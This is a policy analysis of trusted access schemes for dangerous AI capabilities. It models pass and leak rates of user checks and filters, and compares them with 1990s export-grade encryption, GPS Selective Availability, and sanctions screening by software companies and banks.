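| $1.5 million | 1.5 | −$50m | 0 | +$15m | +$82.5m |
| $5 million | 5 | −$400m | 0 | −$90m | +$65m |
| $25 million | 25 | −$2,400m | 0 | −$690m | −$35m |

At r = 0.3, a developer that has only the weak check should release to everyone, and attackers then do $30 million of damage, nearly all of which the strong check would have prevented. At r = 5, the same developer should withhold, and honest users then lose $90 million of benefit that the strong check would have preserved, though it would also have let through $25 million of harm. So even when developers choose correctly given a weak check, they give less dangerous capabilities to too many people and more dangerous ones to too few.

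### What makes a developer choose wrongly

A developer may also choose wrongly because its share of the benefit can differ from its share of the harm. It collects part of the benefit as revenue and bears part of the harm through lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. Let k be the share of the harm it bears divided by the share of the benefit it captures. The developer then acts as if the harm ratio were kr instead of r. For example, a developer that captures 20% of the benefit and bears 6% of the harm has k = 0.3.

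In the example, kr is 0.45. With no check available, this developer releases, although society would be $50 million better off if it withheld. It would still release if it had only the weak check, which beats release only when kr is above 0.57. But the strong check beats release when kr is above 0.11, so the developer would adopt it out of self-interest, and society would gain $82.5 million. A good check can therefore make up for a lot of missing liability. At r = 1.5, any developer with k above about 0.07 would choose the strong check over release, whereas without a check only a developer with k above 0.67 would withhold.

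This works less well if the check is expensive, because the developer pays the whole cost but captures only a fifth of the benefit. The developer would prefer to release if the strong check cost more than about $6.50 per applicant, while society would gain from the check at any price below $82.50. An automated identity check, which Wybitul puts at under $2, is within the developer's limit, but a manual review of someone's contracts and professional references almost certainly costs more.

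The value of k can also be above 1. A developer might take most of the blame for an attack while earning little from the attacks its customers prevented. With k = 2 and r = 0.8, it would withhold a capability whose release would benefit society. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a developer that maximises its profit minus a share of the harm, and argues that private incentives can make a company too restrictive or too permissive. A company that profits from customers' dependence on its hosted service may restrict too much, because it ignores the defensive work that its restrictions prevent. A company that wants its model to become a standard may release too much, because other people bear the harm from misuse.

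A rule that tolerates no leak has the same effect as an infinitely large k. Unless the developer has a check with l = 0, it must withhold, even if r is tiny. Anthropic in effect had to do this under the order of June 2026, which allowed no unlicensed access by foreigners. A no-leak rule therefore favours very short lists of approved users. Their pass rate may be very low, but admitting 1% of honest users and no attackers is still better than admitting nobody.

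Regulators could instead set a ceiling on harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the world's losses from cybercrime. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, access controls would have to cut it to about 1.5% of that level, so the strong check, with its 5% leak, would fail. These estimates use illustrative values and put the benefit to defenders at zero. A ceiling can forbid a release that does far more good than harm, because it limits the harm, lr times the benefit, without comparing lr with t.

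### Content filters in the same terms

The formula also covers content filters, if t is the share of the honest benefit that survives the filter and l is the share of the harm that survives. Anterola and colleagues assume that filters leave between 45% and 60% of the harm from public access, depending on the attackers' skill, or about 58% overall. They assume that a trusted access programme leaves about 0.5% overall. They give no pass rates, so their figures alone are not enough to tell whether either measure reduces harm enough to justify the benefit that honest users lose.

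Wybitul reports that one existing type of filter wrongly refuses about 0.5% of queries. If such a filter has a leak of 58%, it is the best option for r from about 0.01 to 1.7. It is worth having even for a fairly harmless capability because it refuses so few honest queries, but it cannot make a very dangerous one safe to release. A trusted access programme with a leak of 0.5% could refuse 70% of honest applicants and still be better than withholding up to r = 60. Filters are therefore better suited to low harm ratios and user checks to high ones.

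The 0.5% is an average over all queries, but the formula uses the pass rate for the capability in question. If a filter blocks a whole topic, t is close to 0 for people who work on that topic.

Measured pairs of error rates are scarce. Anderljung and Hazell cite one for an early OpenAI classifier meant to recognise AI-written text. It caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of other text. A platform that blocked everything the classifier flagged would have t = 0.91 and l = 0.74. Blocking flagged text would be the best policy only for r between about 0.35 and 1.2.

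Wybitul's case for combining filters with verification depends on what the developer does today. If the developer refuses a type of request, a check adds t − lr. Wybitul wants verification strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries. In the model, strict enough means that l is below t/r. The weak check meets this condition at r = 1.5 but not at r = 5.

If the developer answers the requests today, a check adds r(1 − l) − (1 − t), which may be negative. Wybitul concedes that in that case even a perfect system would burden honest users, but considers the trade-off already favourable for pathogen biology. This judgement relies on an estimate that 0.85% of queries would need verification. The estimate comes from a keyword search over the topics of a million conversations on Claude's free and Pro plans, so it leaves out companies that use the model through the API. It also doesn't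 measure how many virologists would pass the check, which the loss to them depends on.

A developer that uses both a user check and a filter has to choose their strictness together. In the example, the strong check leaves 10% of the honest users and 95% of the attackers without access, and the harm ratio in this group is about 14. The filter described above is worthwhile only up to a ratio of 1.7, so offering this group the filtered capability would lose about $73 million. A filter for them would have to stop about 93% of the harm. The public version of a model therefore needs a much stricter filter once most honest specialists have moved to a trusted access programme. If most of them don't apply, honest users make up a larger share of the remaining group and the filter can be looser.

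### Attackers who adapt, and harm that averages hide

The leak rate should be the share of harm that gets past the check, rather than the share of attackers. Anterola and colleagues assume that trusted access leaves 0.1% of the harm from the least skilled attackers but 9% of the harm from states, which can use front companies, insiders and stolen accounts. Suppose that five of 100 attackers cause half of the damage, and that a check stops half of those five and 99% of the others. About 3% of the attackers get through, but they would cause about 26% of the harm expected from all 100.

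Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten attempts has about a 40% chance of getting in, and the strong check's gain in the example falls from $82.5 million to about $30 million. The weak check fails if attackers apply three times and honest users once, because it then admits 66% of attackers but only 60% of honest users. So the company needs some way to recognise people it has already refused, such as the identity verification that *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends.

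Identifying users can also deter attackers who would pass the check. Anderljung and Hazell favour measures that make output traceable to a user, because these hardly affect legitimate use and help the authorities punish misuse. If half of the attackers who could pass the weak check stayed away for fear of being traced, its effective leak rate would be 15%, and it would beat withholding up to r = 4 instead of 2. States, and criminals in countries that do not prosecute them, have less to fear, and they may also do the most damage.

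Averages are a poor guide to rare catastrophes. An expected harm of $1.5 million per attacker could mean that each has a one in a thousand chance of causing $1.5 billion of damage. If all 100 attackers get access, there is a roughly 90% chance that nothing happens. In that case, a developer that relied on its own records would estimate r as zero. In their cyber estimate, Anterola and colleagues attribute 73% of the added harm to common crimes such as phishing and simple malware, for which past losses are a reasonable guide. They did not estimate the expected harm for biology because they found the evidence too thin. Commey adds a separate term for irreversible losses, but has to assume its size.

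Both h and b should count only what access adds to the tools people already have. An attacker or defender who can download an equally good open model gains nothing from a release. Commey's model assumes that sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders find substitutes at different speeds. At its baseline speeds, which are also illustrative, about 39% of these attackers and 50% of these defenders would still lack a substitute after a year. Counting only those people would lower r from 1.5 to about 1.2. Opportunistic attackers rarely have another way to get the capability, so a release would still give them nearly all of it. When Commey varied the assumptions across three sets of ranges, controlled access was the best of four release policies in 8% to 32% of cases, depending on the set.

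Finally, h may depend on who gets access first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which defenders find and patch flaws while attackers try to exploit them. Giving both sides successively better models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, raised attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 per round and left defenders hardly better off. Giving defenders Mythos Preview while attackers still had its predecessor lowered them to 0.26. Early access for defenders beat both immediate release and withholding in 80% to 95% of simulations, depending on the model. The inputs came from five expert personas simulated with a single language model, so these percentages reflect only the disagreement among the personas.

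Their game assumes that a developer can admit defenders and exclude attackers perfectly during the head start (t = 1 and l = 0). If a real check comes close enough to this, a period of restricted access can lower h, because many flaws will have patches by the time attackers get the model. A capability that was too dangerous to release at first could then become safe enough to release without a check.

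## Export-grade encryption in the 1990s

In the 1990s, American browser makers had to choose between releasing a dual-use capability, strong encryption, withholding it, and checking users. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects a bank customer's password from thieves, but it also hides the messages of criminals and foreign armies from American intelligence agencies. Until the end of 1996, the US government kept strong encryption on its Munitions List alongside weapons, and companies needed the State Department's permission to export it.

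*Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), moved export control of commercial encryption to the Commerce Department on 30 December 1996. Exporters still needed a licence for every country except Canada. Mass-market software with 40-bit keys could be exempted after a review that might take only seven days. Companies could also export 56-bit software for two years if they promised to work towards products that would let officials with legal authority read messages without the user's knowledge.

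President Clinton declared that encryption exports could do harm even where comparable products were already available abroad. By 1995, an Australian programming library and a British company's web server offered strong encryption, so the controls probably prevented less harm than one would expect from the strength of the software they restricted.

### What 40 bits meant

Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys that an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 128-bit key has vastly more:

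2^128 / 2^40 = 2^88 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26

In July 1995 a member of Cypherpunks, a mailing list for programmers interested in privacy, posted a recording of a Netscape session encrypted with a 40-bit key and challenged others to decrypt it. A researcher at INRIA, a French computing institute, did so in August by trying keys on 112 ordinary workstations. The search took eight days, and trying every possible key would have taken at most 15. A team with members in Britain, Australia and Sweden had found the key two hours earlier. Later that month, volunteers who pooled their computers solved a second challenge in under 32 hours.

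The French machines would have needed about 10^25 years to try every 128-bit key. Reading another session protected by 40-bit encryption would take another eight days of computing, so the researcher still considered it safe enough for credit card numbers, but not for the password to a bank account.

### Checking who was downloading

Netscape and Microsoft each made two versions of their browsers, one with 128-bit encryption for Americans and one with 40-bit encryption for everyone. They could give the 40-bit version to anyone, but had to check who was downloading the 128-bit version.

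In July 1996 Netscape asked users for their name, postal address, email address and telephone number. Weinstein (1996), a Netscape employee writing on the Cypherpunks list, explained that the State Department had temporarily approved this procedure on condition that the company keep the answers in case investigators needed them. The form warned users that false statements broke the arms export rules. In August Microsoft (1996) announced that its users would have to complete an online affidavit, and that it would check whether each request came from inside the United States.

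The December 1996 rule made similar checks a general requirement. A download site had to verify that every computer requesting the software was in the United States, tell the user about the export controls, and obtain an acknowledgement. It could use other precautions only if the bureau approved them in writing.

The rule also defined exports of encryption software more narrowly than the deemed-export doctrine behind the June 2026 order. Giving the software to a foreigner inside the United States counted as an export only if the recipient was a foreign country's embassy or affiliate. A Brazilian student in Ohio could therefore download the 128-bit browser. Under a similar definition, Anthropic could have sorted most of its users by internet address and kept its American service running.

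Even this easier test rejected some honest users. Microsoft's *Unable to Download 128-Bit Version of Internet Explorer* (1997) describes how the company's server refused the download if a user's internet address did not match the registration records of their internet provider. The server could also refuse people whose employer routed their traffic through a shared proxy server. Microsoft told these users that it could not recognise them as US or Canadian citizens, although the server had checked only the registration of an address. It advised them to contact their internet provider.

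Applicants could easily get past Netscape's form with invented details. One applicant in Cleveland accidentally typed a New York area code, and the server rejected the form because the code did not match the address. The check caught an honest user's mistake, but a foreigner with an American telephone directory could have supplied a matching address and area code. Green (1996) pointed out in reply that foreigners usually had no need to do this, because foreign download sites already carried the American version. May (1996) repeats Green's later report that an American shop was selling the 128-bit browser for $29 and that the clerk had not asked for a passport.

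These reports come from opponents of the controls, but any check on downloads has the weakness they describe. Once one person had taken a copy abroad, everyone else could get it without going through the check. The leak rate for people willing to look was therefore close to 100%, while the pass rate for Americans was lower. In the simple model, a check that admits a larger share of malicious users than of honest ones is never the best option.

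The controls did affect people who took whatever version a company offered first. They kept ordinary foreign users on 40-bit encryption, which may have helped intelligence agencies read their traffic. They also weakened the security of people they were supposed to protect, since export browsers were common inside the United States too, according to VeriSign, which sells website certificates. Criminals had more reason than either group to look for the strong version.

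### Server-Gated Cryptography

Banks needed encryption stronger than 40 bits for customers abroad. In June 1997 Netscape announced that it had permission to export a browser with 128-bit encryption. Glenn (1997) forwarded the press release to the Cypherpunks list in *Netscape, 128-bit export*. However, the exported browser could use strong encryption only with banks, as McCullagh (1998) noted in *Fortification*. Microsoft obtained similar permission, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Techno-Boost for International Commerce* (1997).

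Both companies enforced the limit through the bank's certificate. A secure website has a certificate, a small file in which an outside company, the certificate authority, vouches for the site's identity. Microsoft's system was called Server-Gated Cryptography and Netscape's was called Step-Up. The University of Cambridge's *Server Gated Cryptography* and NetIQ's *Using Step-Up Cryptography* describe the main steps:

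1. The browser maker shipped an export browser that contained the code for strong encryption but left it switched off.
2. A bank applied to one of the few certificate authorities that could issue a special certificate. If the authority was satisfied that the bank was eligible, it issued a certificate with an extra entry permitting strong encryption.
3. When a customer connected, the browser opened an ordinary weak session, read the bank's certificate, and checked both the issuer and the extra entry.
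4. If the certificate was valid, the browser negotiated again inside the weak session and switched to 128-bit keys. With any other website, it stayed at 40 bits.

This was an early trusted access scheme that approved organisations. Unlike current programmes for security professionals, it gave most of the benefit to the applicants' customers. A bank customer in Paris got strong encryption without proving anything to Netscape. The certificate authorities had to vet only the banks, a far smaller group than the world's browser users.

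The scheme also limited what people could do with strong encryption. A smuggler could check an account balance over a 128-bit connection but could not use the same feature to write secretly to an accomplice. The bank could read everything sent to it, so the police could presumably still ask it for records. This made it much less risky to allow strong encryption without vetting individual users.

The scheme was weak because the strong encryption code was already on every user's computer. In February 1998, eight months after Netscape's announcement, outside programmers released software that removed the restriction, as McCullagh reported. The bank's certificate could control what an unmodified browser did, but Netscape could not stop people from modifying their own copies.

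Officials nevertheless extended the scheme. The Bureau of Export Administration (1998) allowed exports of encryption with any key length to banks and financial institutions in specified countries. InternetNews' *VeriSign To Expand Sale of 128-Bit Certificates* reports that VeriSign then won approval to sell its special certificates to online merchants, health care and insurance organisations, and foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Each new category let in more legitimate users but gave the certificate authorities another kind of organisation to verify. Netscape's ordinary export browser improved more slowly, moving from 40 bits to 56 with version 4.6, according to SillyDog701's *Encryption Level*.

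### The rules loosen, but the weak keys remain

In January 2000 the government gave up most of this sorting. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export encryption of any key length to individuals and businesses after a technical review, and sell retail products to foreign governments as well. The rule counted free and anonymous downloads as retail and exempted them from download screening. It also absorbed the separate exceptions for banks, merchants and health care.

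Sites distributing other encryption software that needed screening now had to check only for foreign-government addresses, such as those ending in ".gouv" or ".mil". Exports to seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, remained forbidden. Netscape soon offered its 128-bit browser worldwide in 23 languages, according to InternetNews' *Netscape Goes International with Strong-Encryption Browser*.

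There was still no better way to identify downloaders. The government said it wanted to promote electronic commerce and privacy while still reviewing products before sale and reviewing exports to foreign governments. It was also under pressure from a lawsuit in which a Berkeley doctoral student argued that the controls violated free speech, and from companies worried that European rivals would soon be able to sell encryption freely within Europe.

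Browsers and websites kept supporting the old keys so that they could still work with older software. In March 2015, more than 15 years after the rule changed, researchers announced an attack called FREAK. Flaws in many browsers let an attacker who could interfere with a connection downgrade it to export-grade encryption if the website still accepted it. In May a team that included several of the same researchers published Logjam, which exploited a different kind of export-grade key. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet for servers exposed to FREAK, and Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues did the same for Logjam.

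| Servers that accepted the weak keys | FREAK, 3 March 2015 | FREAK, a week later | Logjam, May 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure sites among the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| Secure sites with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% | 3.4% |
| All secure web servers | 26.3% | 11.8% | not given |
| Mail servers using the SMTP protocol | not given | not given | 14.8% |

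The 36.7% figure exaggerates how many separate organisations had neglected their settings. Infosec Institute's *The FREAK Vulnerability* quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green as saying that the vast majority of these sites appeared to belong to content distribution networks such as Akamai, which deliver web pages for many customers. A few such companies could fix many sites at once, which explains the fall to 6.5% within a week. The share among popular domains barely moved, and on 10 March the list still included the websites of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

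The scans counted servers that would accept weak keys, not actual attacks. Site owners and programmers also share the blame, since they had 15 years to remove the old options. But the options existed only because the government had required a weaker product for foreigners. In the simple model, withholding has a value of zero, on the assumption that people who are refused a capability are no worse off than before. Export-grade encryption left some users worse off, because a weakness created for foreigners in the 1990s later exposed Americans using modern browsers.

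### The GPS signal

The US government handled satellite navigation differently. GPS satellites broadcast to anyone with a receiver, and the system has no way to distinguish a hiker from a missile crew. For years the government deliberately added errors to the public signal, a practice called Selective Availability, while the American military and users it approved could use an accurate one. Civilians everywhere got positions that could be wrong by about 100 metres.

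The government stopped adding the errors at midnight Greenwich time on 1 May 2000, which reduced the typical inaccuracy to 10 or 20 metres. In his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) said that the United States had shown it could deny the signals in a particular region when its security was at risk. According to threat assessments, ending the errors would also have minimal impact on national security.

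At the White House's *Press Briefing* (2000), Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defence, said the policy had been to keep the errors "until we have an ability to deny it". As an example, he said the military might block the signal in the Balkans while people in Berlin or Athens kept using it. He refused to explain the method or say how small the affected area could be, so outsiders could not judge how precise the control was.

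Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) lists theories that Clinton had other motives: to undercut a planned European system, to influence an international radio conference that was about to open, or to help Vice President Al Gore's presidential campaign. Money denied that the conference was a motive. His account fits the timetable, because the Pentagon had begun planning the change in December 1998 and finished the decisive test around February 2000. Clinton had already committed the government in 1996 to ending the errors by 2006, mainly for civilian and commercial reasons, so regional denial probably explains the early date better than it explains the decision itself.

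The errors had also become less useful. The Coast Guard already ran ground stations that broadcast corrections, and the aviation authorities were building systems accurate to a metre or less. Anyone within range who had a suitable receiver could correct the errors. As with encryption, the restriction increasingly burdened people who had only ordinary receivers.

Regional denial was still a coarse control, since it would cut off ambulances along with enemy troops. But it would affect only one region, and the government needed to use it only during a conflict. People elsewhere, and everyone in peacetime, could have the accurate signal. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the ability to add the errors, according to its page *Selective Availability*.

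### Hosted models can be withdrawn

A browser was a file that people could keep, copy and alter, so a mistaken release was permanent. Open-weight models have the same problem. A developer that hosts its model can close an account or switch the model off entirely, as Anthropic did within hours in June 2026. Such a developer therefore has less reason than Netscape's regulators had to refuse a release just because the first user check might fail. It can also remove an outdated version itself, whereas browser makers had to wait for thousands of website owners to change their settings.

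GPS is closer to a hosted model, because the government can interrupt the service after releasing it. But GPS satellites receive no requests from users, while an AI company can see accounts and conversations and may be able to cut off one person instead of a region. Blocking by region would also work less well for AI, since an attacker can connect through a relay in another country.

The timing of the harm differs too. A GPS-guided weapon needs the signal while in flight, so blocking the signal can stop an attack already under way. A criminal who has used a model to write an exploit can still use the exploit after losing access to the model. Withdrawing access limits how long a hosted model can help attackers, but it prevents much damage only if the developer notices the misuse early.

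## Sanctions compliance by software companies and banks

American companies had to sort their online customers long before they sold access to AI models, because US sanctions forbid them to serve certain places and people. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most of these sanctions programmes. According to Pearl Cohen's *OFAC guidance best compliance practices for virtual currency industry*, the programmes apply to US citizens and permanent residents everywhere, everyone inside the United States, and companies organised there, including their foreign branches.

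### Whom a company must refuse

A comprehensive sanctions programme covers a whole territory. An American company may not do business with the territory or anyone in it unless a licence or exemption applies. GitHub, which stores and shares programmers' code, lists the sanctioned territories as Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Crimea, and the separatist areas of Donetsk and Luhansk in Ukraine.

OFAC also keeps a list of blocked people and organisations, whom American companies must refuse wherever they are. Searching the list for a customer's name is not enough, because of the 50% rule. If blocked persons together own half or more of a firm, directly or through other firms, that firm is blocked too. Two listed businessmen with 25% each are enough, although the firm's own name appears nowhere. (Anthropic applies a similar ownership test to its customers.)

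Even a full search of a customer's owners may not show whether the customer is blocked. OFAC's guidance on sham transactions tells companies to look past legal form to economic reality. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* concludes that the rule is now the minimum a company must check. The law firm Davis Polk connects the guidance to several enforcement actions between 2022 and 2025 over a U.S. trust. OFAC treated the trust as blocked because a blocked person could direct it, though that person owned less than half.

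### Liability without knowledge

Civil liability for breaking these rules is strict. Reed Smith's *OFAC publishes sanctions guidance for the virtual currency industry* (2021) explains that a company can owe a penalty even if it did not know, and had no reason to know, that its customer was forbidden. The maximum penalty under the main sanctions statute is $377,700 per violation (a figure set in January 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Notice Inflation Adjustment to Maximum Civil Monetary Penalty*. Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026* reports that the figure did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown stopped publication of the price index used to adjust it.

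Sanctions law contains no matching penalty for turning away a lawful customer. Suppose, for illustration, that a company earns $50 a year from each subscriber, and that a forbidden subscriber costs it an average of $5,000 in fines and legal fees, after allowing for the chance that nobody notices. The company loses money on any group in which more than 1% of subscribers are forbidden. If the share is 2%, it does best to refuse the whole group, including 49 lawful customers for each forbidden one. Examining each applicant instead is worthwhile only if the examination costs less than the $50 the company stands to earn.

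Companies over-comply when they refuse lawful customers because telling them from forbidden ones is expensive or legally risky. They also do so when they are unsure what the law allows. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says companies apply Iran sanctions on technology exports too broadly, partly because the rules are hard to understand.

### Slack's closed accounts

On 19 December 2018, the workplace messaging company Slack updated the system it used to apply sanctions. The new version closed the accounts of some people who did not live in a sanctioned country, including a doctoral student in Canada and a US citizen in Pennsylvania, according to a Business Insider article carried by Pulse Nigeria.

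Slack relied on the internet addresses from which users connected. In *An apology and an update* (2018), the company said that it held no information about users' nationality or ethnicity and had blocked nobody on those grounds. However, accounts keep a record of past connections, and Six Colors' *Slack bans users who visited embargoed countries* described people who had lost access after using Slack while visiting family in places such as Iran. People with relatives there are the most likely to make such visits, so the check probably still affected people of Iranian descent most, even though it did not use descent as a criterion.

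Slack cut off access by closing entire accounts. Boing Boing's *Slack reportedly bans Iranian users, even if they're not in Iran* (2018) reported that users had no warning and no time to save their data. Slack declined to tell the Associated Press how many people it had cut off.

The National Iranian American Council (NIAC) wrote to Slack on 20 December, arguing that American companies are generally allowed to serve Iranians who live outside Iran. It asked Slack to notify users before closing their accounts and to give them a way to appeal. According to NIAC, Slack replied two days later that it had mistakenly deactivated the accounts of users of Iranian descent outside Iran while updating a system based on internet addresses.

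By then Slack had restored most of the accounts and announced that it would block connections from sanctioned countries instead of closing accounts. An engineer visiting Tehran would lose access only during the trip.

The new method is still a rough guide to whom the law covers. It cuts off the visiting engineer and admits a resident of Tehran who connects through a relay in Germany. Slack acknowledged the second problem in general terms when it warned investors, in a prospectus before its 2019 share listing, that it might have provided its service in breach of sanctions despite its precautions.

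### GitHub's restrictions and its licence

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, began restricting users in Crimea, Iran and Syria in July 2019. It inferred location from IP addresses, payment history and other sources. Its chief executive, Nat Friedman, said the company based the restrictions on residence and location, not nationality or heritage, according to Techdirt's *What Happens When The US Government Tries To Take On The Open*. But some Iranians living abroad complained that GitHub had flagged them.

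GitHub restricted particular features instead of closing accounts. Affected users lost paid services and private repositories, which store code that only invited people can see, but they could still read and contribute to public projects. GitHub's *Global software collaboration in the face of sanctions* (2019) contrasted this with companies that blocked sanctioned countries completely.

The finer control still harmed users. Friedman said that GitHub did not believe the law allowed it to give anyone advance notice. GitHub also believed it could not let restricted users download or delete their private code. They could regain the use of a private repository only by making it public, which they could not undo.

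GitHub's restrictions were coarser for organisations than for individuals. If an organisation's leaders or membership showed sufficient ties to a sanctioned territory, GitHub restricted both the organisation's account and its owner's, so colleagues in other countries also lost access to their shared private work.

Users whom GitHub had flagged in error could appeal by sending proof, and Friedman said the company would lift such restrictions within hours. On GitHub's *Individual Account Appeal Form*, applicants confirm that they do not ordinarily live in a restricted territory, which helps an Iranian in Toronto but not a harmless programmer who lives in such a territory. Silicon Republic's *GitHub has blocked developers from Iran, Syria and Crimea* (2019) describes a 21-year-old developer in Crimea who saw no use in appealing. GitHub had located him correctly, and the law made no exception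 for how he used the service.

GitHub announced in *Advancing developer freedom* (5 January 2021) that a US government licence had ended most of the restrictions on its service in Iran. It could now offer every service there, free or paid, to individuals and to organisations such as universities. GitHub still had to refuse blocked persons and certain government officials, but it no longer had to decide which of its users lived in Iran.

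The 18 months in between harmed people the sanctions were not meant to hurt. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021) points out that when American services are unavailable, Iranians have to rely on domestic ones that the state can monitor and censor, which is especially dangerous for dissidents. Even the licence did not bind other companies, and GitHub warns that the firms processing its payments may still block payments from Iran.

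### Penalties for evidence left unused

Slack acted on weak evidence too readily. OFAC has also penalised companies for failing to use evidence they had.

BitPay, a firm in Atlanta, processes digital currency payments for merchants. It screened the merchants but not their customers, although it often received a customer's name, address and telephone number and, from November 2017, their IP address. Between 2013 and 2018 it handled 2,102 payments from people who appeared to be in Crimea, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan or Syria. OFAC (2021) counted BitPay's failure to screen these customers, despite having enough information to do so, as an aggravating factor.

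Microsoft's 1,339 apparent sanctions violations between 2012 and 2019 had several causes. The company sold software through distributors and resellers, who often did not tell it who the final customer was. When it did know, its systems failed to combine the names, addresses and tax numbers held in different databases. The systems also missed firms owned by blocked persons, and names written in Cyrillic or Chinese. Some staff in Russia deliberately evaded the checks. After Microsoft turned down a subsidiary of Stroygazmontazh, a blocked Russian oil and gas company, these employees placed the subsidiary's orders under a pseudonym. OFAC (2023) counted more than 100 blocked persons who had benefited from the violations.

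| | BitPay, 2021 | Microsoft, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent violations | 2,102 | 1,339 |
| Value of the transactions | $128,583 | $12.1 million |
| Maximum civil penalty | $619.7 million | $404.6 million |
| Settlement with OFAC | $507,375 | $2,980,266 |
| Settlement per violation | $241 | $2,226 |
| Company reported itself | No | Yes |

Microsoft also settled related export violations with the Commerce Department, which brought its total to about $3.3 million.

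Both companies paid less than 1% of the maximum penalty, so a company that planned around the maximum would greatly overestimate its risk. But BitPay paid about four times the value of its forbidden transactions, while Microsoft paid OFAC about a quarter of the value of its own. The difference comes largely from how OFAC calculates penalties. Because Microsoft had reported itself, OFAC started from half the value of its transactions. BitPay had not reported itself, so OFAC used the schedule in its *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines*, which counts any transaction worth less than $1,000 as $1,000. BitPay's forbidden transactions averaged $61, so OFAC started from $2.26 million, more than 17 times their total value, before reducing the sum for the company's size, cooperation and improved controls.

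A company that sells something cheap to many people faces the same risk as BitPay, because each small sale can count as a separate violation. It also earns too little from each customer to pay for a careful check. It therefore has more reason than other businesses to block a whole country by IP address.

Investigating past violations and preventing new ones may cost more than the fine. Microsoft reviewed thousands of past transactions and hired more than 20 Russian-speaking lawyers to read the correspondence. It then built a system that continuously screens customers, with an investigative team covering 16 foreign languages. Few companies could afford this to serve a market the size of Crimea.

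BitPay began blocking internet addresses from four sanctioned countries and requiring an identity document and a selfie for invoices of $3,000 or more. Judging by the average payment, the identity check would have applied to almost none of the 2,102 transactions. The cheap, coarse check on internet addresses presumably prevents most of the violations.

In 2021, OFAC gave the digital currency industry similar advice, recommending location tools and software to detect disguised internet addresses. It also advised companies to screen email addresses and invoices that they had collected for other reasons, according to the National Law Review. According to Capco's *OFAC Sanctions Guidance For Virtual Currency Companies*, a common theme in the cases OFAC cited is that companies are responsible for relevant information they hold but do not use. In one of those cases, the digital wallet company BitGo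 paid $98,830 over 183 apparent violations.

Collecting less data would not protect a company, since it is liable even for violations it did not know about. But once it has a record of a login from Tehran, ignoring that record can count against it. This helps explain Slack's original error. A past connection from Iran was poor evidence that a user lived there, but Slack had the record, and an investigator could later have asked why it had done nothing about it.

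### Banks and money-transfer firms

Banks face the same problem with money-transfer firms, which migrants use to send wages home. These firms need bank accounts to deposit the cash they collect and move it abroad. The bank can identify the firm but not its thousands of customers, just as BitPay checked merchants but not their buyers. If supervising an account properly costs $50,000 a year and the account earns the bank $20,000, the bank will close it even if the firm is honest.

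Banks are said to be de-risking when they close the accounts of whole classes of customers. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, described de-risking in 2014 as avoiding risk instead of managing it. The task force objected to wholesale closures and told banks to judge customers case by case.

In February 2015 Merchants Bank of California closed the accounts of its Somali money-transfer firms. Its federal supervisor had ordered it the previous June to strengthen its controls against money laundering. By most estimates, the bank handled the majority of transfers from the United States to Somalia. Somalis abroad were sending home roughly $1.3 billion a year at the time, mostly through specialised firms, because Somalia had hardly any banks connected to the international banking system. Many recipients had no identity documents,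 and the armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the countryside, so a sender's bank could learn little about where the money ended up.

The problem was much wider than Somalia. In a 2015 World Bank survey for the G20 countries, 28% of the responding money-transfer firms and 45% of their agents said they could no longer get banking services. In another World Bank survey that year, about half of the banking authorities and three quarters of the large international banks reported a decline in correspondent accounts, which banks hold with one another to move money across borders. Firms that had lost an account had more reason to respond, so these figures show that closures were common but do not reliably measure how common.

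Banks and regulators disagreed about the cause of de-risking. Banks blamed the cost of compliance and the fear of punishment, and could point to the French bank BNP Paribas, which agreed in 2014 to pay nearly $9 billion for moving money on behalf of Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients. That case involved deliberate concealment, so it is weak evidence of the danger of an honest mistake. US regulators answered in a 2016 joint fact sheet that bank managers corrected about 95% of compliance deficiencies without any penalty or enforcement action. The Task Force thought it was a misconception that de-risking resulted purely from rules against money laundering, and also named low profits, stricter capital requirements after the financial crisis, and concerns about reputation.

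In its 2023 *De-risking Strategy*, the US Treasury concluded that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions to drop customers. It found that the customers most often affected were small and medium-sized money-transfer firms, charities working in dangerous places, and foreign banks with little business. But the Treasury counted compliance costs among the things that determine profitability, so its conclusion is closer to the banks' own explanation than it first appears. An account can be unprofitable because the bank has to watch it so closely. It is more useful to distinguish banks that fear a fine from banks that cannot recover their costs, because reassurance from a regulator can help only the former.

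*Remittances to Fragile Countries*, a 2018 report by the US Government Accountability Office, described money-transfer firms that turned to other channels, including cash couriers, after banks closed their accounts. It recommended that the Treasury assess the risks of this shift. Cash leaves fewer records than a bank transfer, so closing the accounts may have made it harder to find the few senders who were financing terrorism, while making the service slower and less safe for the rest.

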